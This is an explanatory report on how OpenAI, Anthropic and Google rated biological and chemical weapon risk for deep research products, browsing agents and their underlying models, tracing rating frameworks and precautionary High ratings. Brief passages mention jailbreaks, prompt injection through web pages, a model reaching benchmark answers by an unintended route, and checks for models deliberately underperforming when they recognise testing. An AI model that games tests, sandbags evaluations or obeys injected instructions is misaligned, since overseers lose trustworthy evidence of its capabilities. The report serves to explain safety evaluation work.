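# Published risk findings for deep research and browsing agent products

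## The products and the rules their makers use to rate risk

A deep research product is an AI product that searches the web over many steps and writes a cited report on a user's question. A browsing agent reads websites and also operates them for the user, for example by filling in forms or placing orders. Companies that sell these products test whether they would help someone obtain hazardous information, meaning information that would help a person cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It released a product called deep research in February 2025 and rated its biological risk Medium. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology, as a precaution. The meaning of each rating depends on the rules used at the time, and OpenAI rewrote its rules between the two releases.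 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google, the maker of Gemini, use their own rules.

### What the products do

A person using deep research types a question and can attach files. The model searches, opens pages, reads text, images and PDFs, and changes course when it finds a better lead or reaches a dead end. It can also write and run Python code to analyse data or plot graphs. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), it may read hundreds of sources and returns a report with citations after 5 to 30 minutes. Users can now also edit a research plan before the search starts, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

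OpenAI built deep research on an early version of o3, one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The company trained the model by reinforcement learning, having it attempt browsing tasks while another model graded its answers against a known solution or a marking scheme. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumour and often failed to convey how unsure it was. A reader who doesn't know the subject would struggle to catch such errors, which matters for judging who could make use of hazardous answers.

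Deep research only reads the web, but Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, can also act on it. Operator looks at screenshots of a web browser, moves a cursor and types, and people used it for tasks such as ordering groceries or booking a table. It first ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI (2025) moved it to o3 that May. Such an agent might be able to carry out a practical step towards a weapon, which a tool that only writes reports could not do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of this, with tasks such as running a biological design tool or ordering DNA from a supplier. Operator succeeded 1% of the time. It had particular trouble reading long DNA sequences from screenshots, so the result reflects a clumsy interface at least as much as a lack of biological skill.

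ChatGPT agent combines deep research and Operator. It has deep research's ability to search and write, Operator's visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to the user's data, such as files in Google Drive. It also has a text browser, so it does not have to read everything from screenshots. Before ChatGPT agent, Operator could not analyse data and deep research could not interact with websites (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*).

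OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists several safeguards. The agent asks the user to confirm before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and it pauses on sensitive sites if the user stops watching. The terminal has limited internet access, and OpenAI blocks the agent from some websites. The confirmations mostly protect users from the agent's mistakes and from malicious web pages. They don't stop users who want to do harm, because those users would confirm the action, so OpenAI has to rely on refusals, blocked sites and monitoring to stop them.

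### Why web access might matter

OpenAI recommended deep research for niche information that would otherwise take visits to many websites. This ability also raises concern because some hazardous details are similarly hard to find. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested ChatGPT agent before release, its virologists noted that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

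Combining sources can create risks that the individual sources don't. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) makes this argument most clearly about privacy, where a person's address, hobbies and relatives may each reveal little but together can give a surprisingly full picture of their life. The same reasoning applies to biology, where each page may be harmless and the danger comes from having the right ones in the right order. OpenAI warned that deep research might give more detailed answers than its other models would. One outside tester used it to identify the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

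The last consideration is time. Biosafety and biosecurity specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it could compress days of research into minutes.

One objection to these concerns is that the pages are already public, and anyone with a search engine can open them. OpenAI's first rating scheme, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), included this reasoning. It gave its lowest rating to a model about as useful as textbooks and search engines, because such a model changes very little. A sceptic could add that some of what a weapon maker needs is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a procedure themselves or by knowing those who have. A search can't retrieve this knowledge because nobody has written it down.

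The objection is strongest against a product that only fetches pages. But a search engine leaves the user to think of the right query, judge which results to trust and fit the pieces together, and beginners are bad at all three. A product that does these things well offers something a search engine does not. How much it offers has to be measured, and the amount is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with the AI than with other resources. OpenAI's 2023 framework outlined such tests under the label "GPT vs search", in which one group would have a search engine and the other a search engine plus the model.

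The effect of uplift also depends on who receives it. Expert uplift makes a trained biologist faster or more capable, while novice uplift increases the number of potential attackers by enabling more people to obtain a weapon. OpenAI reasoned in 2023 that helping experts create a known threat carried limited risk because they already had the expertise, as well as reputations, whereas helping people with basic training would be a major change.

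### What system cards report

A system card is a company's public report on the safety tests and safeguards of a model or product. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI has committed to publishing, for major releases, what it tested, what it found in each category of dangerous capability and why it decided to release, though it may redact or summarise details for safety or commercial reasons. It published the ChatGPT agent card on the day of the launch, 17 July 2025, but the deep research card came out on 25 February 2025, about three weeks after the first paying subscribers got the product and on the day OpenAI extended access to a larger group.

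The results in a card can refer to the model or to the whole product, and the two are easy to confuse. The model is the trained network, and the product also includes its tools, output filters, list of blocked sites and the systems that watch for abuse. If testers put dangerous questions to the released model, they mostly learn how often it refuses. To find out what dangerous information it can provide, they need a helpful-only model, which is a version without refusal training. The deep research card uses the term "pre-mitigation" for a similar version, which OpenAI kept for research and never released.

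Versions of the same product can score very differently. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, OpenAI found that pre-mitigation deep research, without web access, scored above 20% in every category, while the safeguarded versions reliably refused and scored zero on the physical steps. The zero reflects what a user gets by asking plainly, but someone might get the higher-scoring answers if the safeguards failed. Neither result measures how hard the safeguards are to bypass. To find out, testers have to attack them, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

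OpenAI tested deep research with browsing on and with browsing off, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing both the version tested and whether browsing was on. OpenAI also describes its capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability than its testers saw.

### OpenAI's rules before and after April 2025

OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require is called the Preparedness Framework. The December 2023 version applied to Operator and deep research. It had four levels, which OpenAI defined as follows for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:

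| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do if the model is still at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | Release it |
| Medium | Help existing experts create a known threat, meaningfully better than other resources do | Release it |
| High | Help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat, or enable an expert to develop a new one | Develop it further, but not release it |
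| Critical | Help anyone at all create a known threat, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or make a threat from start to finish through connected equipment | Neither release it nor develop it further |

OpenAI rated each model before and after applying safeguards, which it calls mitigations. It could release a model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or below. A model rated High before mitigation could therefore still be released if the safeguards lowered its score to Medium or below.

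OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, drops the Low and Medium ratings and keeps High and Critical. OpenAI said the dropped levels had played no operational part in its preparedness work, which is a little odd, since seven weeks earlier it had published four Medium ratings for deep research under a rule that made Medium the limit for release. The two remaining ratings now describe capability alone, so safeguards do not lower them. OpenAI may release a High model once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

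A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what novices could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat is now rated Critical.

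OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but in trials with volunteers, novices are usually people without training in biology. Even if complete beginners fail in a trial, someone with a year or two of relevant study might still succeed.

A Medium rating from February 2025 and a High rating from July 2025 were made under different versions of the rules, so they are not on the same scale. The underlying concern changed little, though. Under both versions, the biology rating depended mainly on whether the model could help people with basic training make a known weapon.

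The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, advises on these ratings. Under the 2025 rules, every model in scope first goes through automated tests with preset warning scores. The group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts. It also weighs the quality of the evidence, so the scores alone don't decide the rating. If a model is High, the group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

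### Anthropic's and Google's schemes

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards, not danger ratings. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 pairs them with capability thresholds. The threshold closest to OpenAI's High is CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model at that threshold needs ASL-3 safeguards, which cover misuse by users and theft of the model. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

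The policy's most distinctive rule is that Anthropic must show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. ASL-3 can therefore apply to a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, and Anthropic expected such uncertainty to last for some time. Because someone may jailbreak or steal the model, the tests must include versions without the training that makes it refuse requests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and share it with the board before release. These are the rules as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026.

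Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. This is the third version, published on 22 September 2025, after a second version that February. Google defines its threshold for these weapons by attackers' resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic refer to attackers' training. A model reaches Google's threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

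Google also runs what it calls early warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold that a model is meant to cross before it reaches the critical level, with enough margin to last until the next assessment. A model that crosses an alert threshold may not have reached the critical level, but Google examines it more closely, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response plan. If Google concludes that the model has reached the critical level, it must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before release.

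Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, much as OpenAI measures it against the tools of 2021. Neither company can therefore claim that a product adds no uplift because a rival's chatbot would give the same help. Both can consider rivals when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Google may take into account that other public models are equally capable and less protected. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly that it has done so and remain more protective than that competitor.

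## OpenAI's ratings, from Medium to a precautionary High

### Medium in every category

In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research Medium overall and Medium in each of the four categories in its 2023 framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's reasons for its ratings varied by category. On university-level hacking challenges, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1, an earlier reasoning model, even without web access. It wrote impressive persuasive arguments, but OpenAI thought it too slow and expensive for a mass influence campaign. In the model autonomy category, which covers long unsupervised tasks and AI that speeds up AI research, it handled well-specified coding jobs but did poorly on tests resembling real machine-learning research.

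In biology, OpenAI found that deep research could help experts with the "operational planning" of reproducing a known biological threat, which roughly matches the 2023 definition of Medium. Biology and chemistry determined the rating for the whole weapons category, because OpenAI believed the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It had less evidence for this judgment, since its testers used no classified information and so could not assess some of the steps.

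OpenAI then warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, the threshold for a High rating, and that it expected models to cross that threshold soon. A separate group of specialists thought the average novice would not yet be fully able to make such a threat with deep research's help. OpenAI also urged others to prepare for a world where information is much less of an obstacle, for example by strengthening the physical security of dangerous materials.

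On the four-level scale, a model just short of High gets the same Medium rating as one just above Low, and in February the difference had no formal consequence. The "on the cusp" remark is therefore more informative than the rating. It also referred to OpenAI's models in the plural, so the concern was not specific to a product that searches the web.

### The warning of June 2025

The forecast became firmer in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blog post of 18 June. OpenAI now expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology, while o3 and its other current models remained below it. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach that level. He was worried about people replicating threats that experts already know well, and did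 not think models could yet create new ones.

In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they can't definitively predict misuse in the real world. But it said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack or accident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless stand-in tasks, which would come closer to a direct measurement, but it did not intend to delay safeguards until the results came in.

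Heidecke also told Axios that the safeguards had to be ready early because a system that caught 99% of harmful requests, or even one that failed only once in 100,000 times, would not be good enough. OpenAI needed something like "near perfection", with human reviewers fast enough to catch what the automated systems missed. By June it had put early versions of these protections on o3 and other models and used them to fix problems in its human review process. Much of the safeguard system was therefore in place when the first High rating came a month later.

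### The July decision and the argument for it

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". The agent stayed below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where its results were similar to o3's. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests and uses them to guide the chemistry rating too, because biological threats can do more harm.

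OpenAI's argument takes up only a few sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. OpenAI's previous models were already on the cusp of High.
2. ChatGPT agent improved on them in biology by an increment.
3. Each recent increment may look minor when considered alone.
4. Added together, such increments can carry a model over the threshold.
5. OpenAI should therefore apply the safeguards that a High model requires.

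The third and fourth steps guard against the natural mistake of comparing each new model only with the one before it. OpenAI defines High by comparison with the tools of 2021, so a company that made this mistake could pass a long series of models as "not much different from the last" while the distance from 2021 kept growing. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale, successive models are at 94, 96, 98 and 101, and no test can place a model to within better than five points. Then no test will show that the fourth model is the one that crosses the threshold.

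This is also why the argument doesn't need a decisive result. A company in this position that waits for definitive evidence will probably get it too late. The most direct proof would be a trial in which novices try to make a real weapon, which nobody can run. Available tests measure parts of the task, such as knowledge or the ability to spot a fault in a laboratory procedure, and OpenAI regards its scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

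The fourth step shows that small gains can push a model over the threshold, but not that they have. The fifth step therefore follows only if wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe is much worse than wrongly treating a safe one as dangerous. OpenAI had stated this premise in June, when it justified acting early "given the stakes". Treating a safe model as dangerous also has a downside, mostly for biologists whose legitimate questions the agent declines to answer. OpenAI accepted this and planned a less restricted version for vetted users in fields such as biodefence. The premise seems reasonable because the possible harms are so unequal.

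The second step is weaker. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gain little from retrieving and combining sources, and better on tasks that gain a lot. That kind of improvement is a concern in a browsing agent, but it is uneven. If it is too small to count, the argument has to rest on earlier models having been close to the High threshold. That was equally true of o3, which OpenAI had rated below High only a month before. The reasoning therefore supports a High rating for ChatGPT agent but doesn't fully explain why the previous model didn't get one. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had spent the intervening time getting the safeguards to work.

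### What a precautionary rating commits OpenAI to

When OpenAI treats a model as High as a precaution, it has not found that the model is High, but it must meet the same requirements as if it had. The Safety Advisory Group therefore still had to find the safeguards for ChatGPT agent sufficient. It did so based on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of that report.

News coverage easily loses this distinction. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) writes that the classification means the model can provide meaningful assistance to novices. OpenAI does define the threshold that way, but it had just said that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent met it. OpenAI could not rule out such assistance and decided to act as though the agent could give it.

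The rating was also easier to give in July than it would have been in February, because after the April rewrite OpenAI no longer had to lower a High rating before a launch. This probably makes OpenAI more willing to err on the side of caution. A High rating from July 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of alarm inside the company than one from February would have been.

OpenAI went beyond what the threshold required by also putting protections in place before launch against the model directly helping experts to create, modify and deploy known threats. Outside specialists had pointed to this danger, in addition to novice uplift, while mapping how an attack might unfold. This kind of help has had no separate rating since OpenAI dropped the Medium level.

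To decide where protection mattered most, OpenAI worked through how different attackers might misuse a known respiratory virus. It called a step critical if failing at it would badly delay an attacker or make them give up, if the step was common to several kinds of attacker, and if AI could play a central part in it. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model over weeks or months. OpenAI says this analysis is sensitive to its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and that it will revisit those assumptions as conditions change.

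That is a promise to revisit the threat model, but OpenAI did not say in the ChatGPT agent card what would lead it to withdraw the rating. Such a condition would be hard to write because the tests are too coarse to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. New models also tend to be more capable than old ones, so the argument from small gains applies at least as strongly to each of them. The rating therefore stays in place for later models unless better evidence arrives from elsewhere.

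OpenAI ran one trial with novices before the launch, a written quiz on which the agent did not greatly improve their performance. But OpenAI used the trial to check the product with its safeguards in place, while the rating concerns what the model could do without them. The result was therefore no reason to lower the rating.

### How OpenAI's staff defended the decision

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, answered sceptics on social media around the time of the launch. Nolan quotes him as saying that the view that models only provide what a search would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". He called the risk very real, based on evaluations by OpenAI and its outside experts. He conceded that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards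 would have been "deeply irresponsible".

Barak's limited claim about search is well supported. The Medium rating for deep research had already implied some uplift for experts. Some of OpenAI's test questions also test tacit knowledge, and deep research beat most of the specialists on them even with browsing turned off. But these questions were multiple-choice, and a model that can supply information a search engine can't find may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. His answer rebuts the objection that there is no uplift at all. High requires much more than some uplift, and on this point Barak claimed no more certainty than OpenAI did in the card.

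He also argued that biology worries OpenAI more than nuclear weapons do because materials are less of an obstacle for a biological threat, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. He said an unprotected ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice closer to a specialist's, but he did not claim it could do the same for laboratory skills. In June, OpenAI had put slightly more weight on physical obstacles, noting that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

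Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, repeated the card's position that the company had no definitive evidence but had switched on the safeguards anyway. She and Barak were both speaking for the company that built the product, so their remarks help explain the decision but don't independently support it.

### The rating after ChatGPT agent

Three weeks later, OpenAI extended the High rating from a product that could operate a browser to its main model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, treated gpt-5-thinking, the part of GPT-5 that handles harder problems, as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It gave the same reason in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence.

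OpenAI sounded more certain in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI wrote that its biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical, with no mention of precaution. Later in the card, it returned to its usual wording and said it was "treating this launch as High", as it had done for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have meant only that the model reached the scores the company uses as warning signs, which is a weaker claim than saying a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

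The same release shows how widely safeguards can vary under a High rating. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that its general models would decline, although the model still refuses requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers as they appear, relying mainly on vetting and giving access only to approved organisations.

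By July 2026 OpenAI was treating cheap models as High too. All three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) received the rating, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI gave the same rating to the updated Sol and Luna models it released in August, when it also widened access for free ChatGPT users.

In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling the rating precautionary. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI believes that practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is a main bottleneck for novices, so it runs four tests of this skill. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the warning score on three, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Two of those three tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

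OpenAI also scores these tests cautiously. Because refusals hide a model's capabilities, OpenAI calculates an additional score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-6 Astra passed one of the three tests only on this adjusted score. This method can make a model look more capable just because it refuses more often. OpenAI recognised this and attributed most of the large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's scores to safety training.

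OpenAI also came closer here to saying what might end the precaution. It wrote that further evidence from laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", but did not say what result would be enough, or whether the change would be to a lower rating or to a High without the qualification. Such studies are the right kind of evidence, because observing novices doing lab work would test the assumption behind the four written tests.

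OpenAI did not extend the precaution to Critical, the rating for help with highly dangerous new threats. GPT-6 Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that rating, which ask the model to predict things like the effect of a change to a protein. OpenAI acknowledges that most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On one test, about how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble, the model scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. The other results were further below their thresholds, so describing the model as "on the cusp" of Critical would overstate the results. The argument OpenAI used in July 2025 would apply to Critical too if scores kept rising, and the company has begun to plan safeguards for models that reach that rating.

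OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". By OpenAI's own reasoning, this is only mildly reassuring, because the precaution was meant for cases where there is no big step from one model to the next. Some of OpenAI's newer tests are aimed at the work of trained researchers. In one, described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

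### Which rating covers deep research and agent mode now

OpenAI gave deep research and ChatGPT agent their own biology ratings. Its ratings from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 apply to models, and it has treated newer agents as extensions of the models that power them. When OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots in September 2026, it covered them in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, on the grounds that they build on existing capabilities. In August it had noted that its coding agent, Codex, and ChatGPT Work were still using the July versions of GPT-5.6, which it had already rated High. To find the biology rating for a current version of deep research or agent mode, a reader has to know which model runs it.

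A rating based on the underlying model works well if the testers gave the model tools like those in the product. ChatGPT agent differed from o3 mainly in its ability to find and combine sources, which is a reason for some caution. If OpenAI improved the search tools in deep research without changing the model, such a rating could miss the gain.

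## What Google and Anthropic concluded about their models

In 2025, Google and Anthropic each found that their tests could no longer show that a new model was safely below the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic reached this conclusion in May about Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 safeguards. Google reached it in August about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and added safeguards while it studied the model further. Google later concluded that Deep Think had been below its critical level. Both companies were assessing models, whereas OpenAI rated deep research and ChatGPT agent, which are products that search the web.

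### Reports on models and reports on products

*Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of model reports, had no entry for Gemini Deep Research in late November 2026, so readers had to rely on the card for the underlying model, as with OpenAI's current products. The index had a card, dated 7 October 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates on-screen interfaces for a user.

The index had no card for Gemini 4 Carbon either. Kavukcuoglu announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), so by late November it had been on general release for about two weeks.

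Google's testing rules help explain why a product might have no report. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company runs its early warning evaluations before a new frontier model's first outside release. It repeats the risk assessment for later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It judges this partly from automated benchmarks of skills such as coding and reasoning. A product that adds web search to an already assessed model would therefore need a new assessment only if Google considered the search a meaningful new capability.

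Anthropic reports tests of search and browsing in its models' system cards. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has sections on web research by several agents working together, malicious computer use, and prompt injection in a browser, where a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored about 84% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and about 87% with several agents. Anthropic lowered both scores slightly after finding runs in which the model had reached the answer by an unintended route.

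These are strong scores at the central skill of a deep research product. But Anthropic reports them among the model's general capabilities and covers the biology tests, which use their own methods, in a separate chapter. A high BrowseComp score and a biology score below a danger threshold don't show how the model would do on the biology test with search.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the early warning

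Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, at first without a model card (Fortune, 2025). The model set off Google's alert for cyberattacks but not the one for CBRN weapons. Deep Think, a reasoning model that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, was the first to set off the CBRN alert. It is separate from Deep Research, despite the similar name.

Google ran its full set of evaluations on Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) concludes that Deep Think knew enough about parts of some CBRN attack scenarios for Google to treat it as having reached the alert threshold. Google wrote that "further study is required" to determine whether it had also reached the critical level. At the time, a model reached that level if it could help a "low-resourced actor" with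 scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and the help was significant enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

Google said it could not rule out that Deep Think was capable of helping someone cause mass casualties, but it did not conclude that the model had this capability. It launched the model with extra safeguards and an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before release.

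The alert came mainly from expert judgement. Google asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through specific attack scenarios and consider everything a poorly resourced attacker would need. It then surveyed them on how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about an attacker's chances without the model, but they estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish the estimates.

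A model that helps with some parts of an attack may add little to the chance of completing it. If an attack had five difficult steps and a novice had a one-in-five chance at each, the chance of completing all five would be about 0.03%. A model that doubled the chance at two of the steps would quadruple that, but only to about 0.13%. This hypothetical example shows why Google paid so much attention to bottlenecks, the complex steps that an attack can't succeed without. Deep Think gave precise and potentially actionable answers in some fields, but they did not get the experts through all the key bottlenecks.

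The other evidence was also mixed. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the external multiple-choice tests Google reported, which covered virology, laboratory protocols and general knowledge relevant to weapons. Google considers this knowledge necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Deep Think's answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate.

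Outside testers reported similar interim results. They found that the model showed specific and sometimes actionable technical ability and planned better, but its answers varied and occasionally contained errors that only an expert would spot. These errors would particularly hinder the attackers described in Google's threshold if they lacked training as well as money. Google also stressed obstacles that the model can't remove, including the difficulty of getting restricted materials and tools.

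### Gemini 3 Pro under a different threshold

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold, which is below the critical level. It had also finished studying Deep Think, an older model, and concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Google stated the Deep Think conclusion in one sentence and did not explain its analysis.

The test scores don't suggest that Gemini 3 Pro is less dangerous than Deep Think, although the rating alone does. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, with a notable gain on questions about cloning DNA. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

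The rating fell because Google had rewritten the threshold in September. Google said it now assesses likely real-world harm more directly and gives less weight to capability in isolation.

This change is defensible because a model can answer hard biology questions without making an attack much more likely. It also makes the result depend more on estimates of how attackers behave and how much damage they would do. Google calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data. It says it allows a safety margin for this uncertainty, and it kept safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

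Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail an attacker would need and added little to what is already on the web. In the red-teaming exercise, experts divided each attack scenario into stages, briefly summarized what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone, and then tried to get something more useful from the model. In biology, chemistry and radiology, most of the benefit was time saved by pulling public information together. In the nuclear scenarios, the answers were generally accurate and actionable, but again offered little beyond what is on the web.

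Outside testers looking at chemical and biological risks reached a similar view. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but that people with less training got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. Google also considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial with novices, though that trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

How reassuring these findings are depends on how much the time saved matters. Google judged that it was not enough to cause additional severe harm, which is plausible for a beginner who couldn't carry out the work anyway. But Google defines its threshold by an attacker's resources, so it also covers a trained biologist with little money, and trained people were the ones who benefited. Deep research products are also designed largely to save time. A product that collected and compared sources better than the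 model alone would probably increase the kind of uplift Google found.

Google ran the full set of evaluations on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran only limited further tests on the final version because its benchmarks showed no material change in capability between the two.

### The lower tier for Gemini 4

Google changed its framework again in April 2026. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these levels mark risk that is significant but not yet critical, and reaching one leads to assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. This makes the scheme a little more like OpenAI's old four-level scale.

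Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) uses the new tier, assessing CBRN risk separately against the tracked and critical levels. Google also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Such underperformance could make a model look safer than it is, and neither a new threshold nor a larger safety margin would reveal this.

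### Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests at two levels. The lower level covered whether the model could help people with basic technical training, and the upper level covered more capable attackers. The tests included long virology tasks, questions about images from virology work, and attempts to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic also ran a trial that measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

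Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that requires them. In a later post about biological risk, Anthropic called the decision precautionary and wrote that the model had improved to the point where the company "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds. Anthropic focused on biological weapons because it thought the consequences could be so severe.

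Anthropic published more evidence for its decision than Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted more than ten CBRN evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and rated the level of detail high, compared with moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's larger set of tests still did not settle the main question.

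### How the reasoning compares with OpenAI's

OpenAI's explanation for ChatGPT agent two months later sounds almost the same as Anthropic's, but OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that its model had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic lacked convincing evidence that its model was below it. A developer can lack both kinds of evidence about the same model, and probably will whenever the model is close to a threshold and the tests are imprecise.

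The difference matters because the two companies have different rules for handling uncertainty. Under Anthropic's policy, inconclusive tests automatically led to ASL-3. OpenAI's rules left more to judgement, so the company needed its argument from small gains to justify caution.

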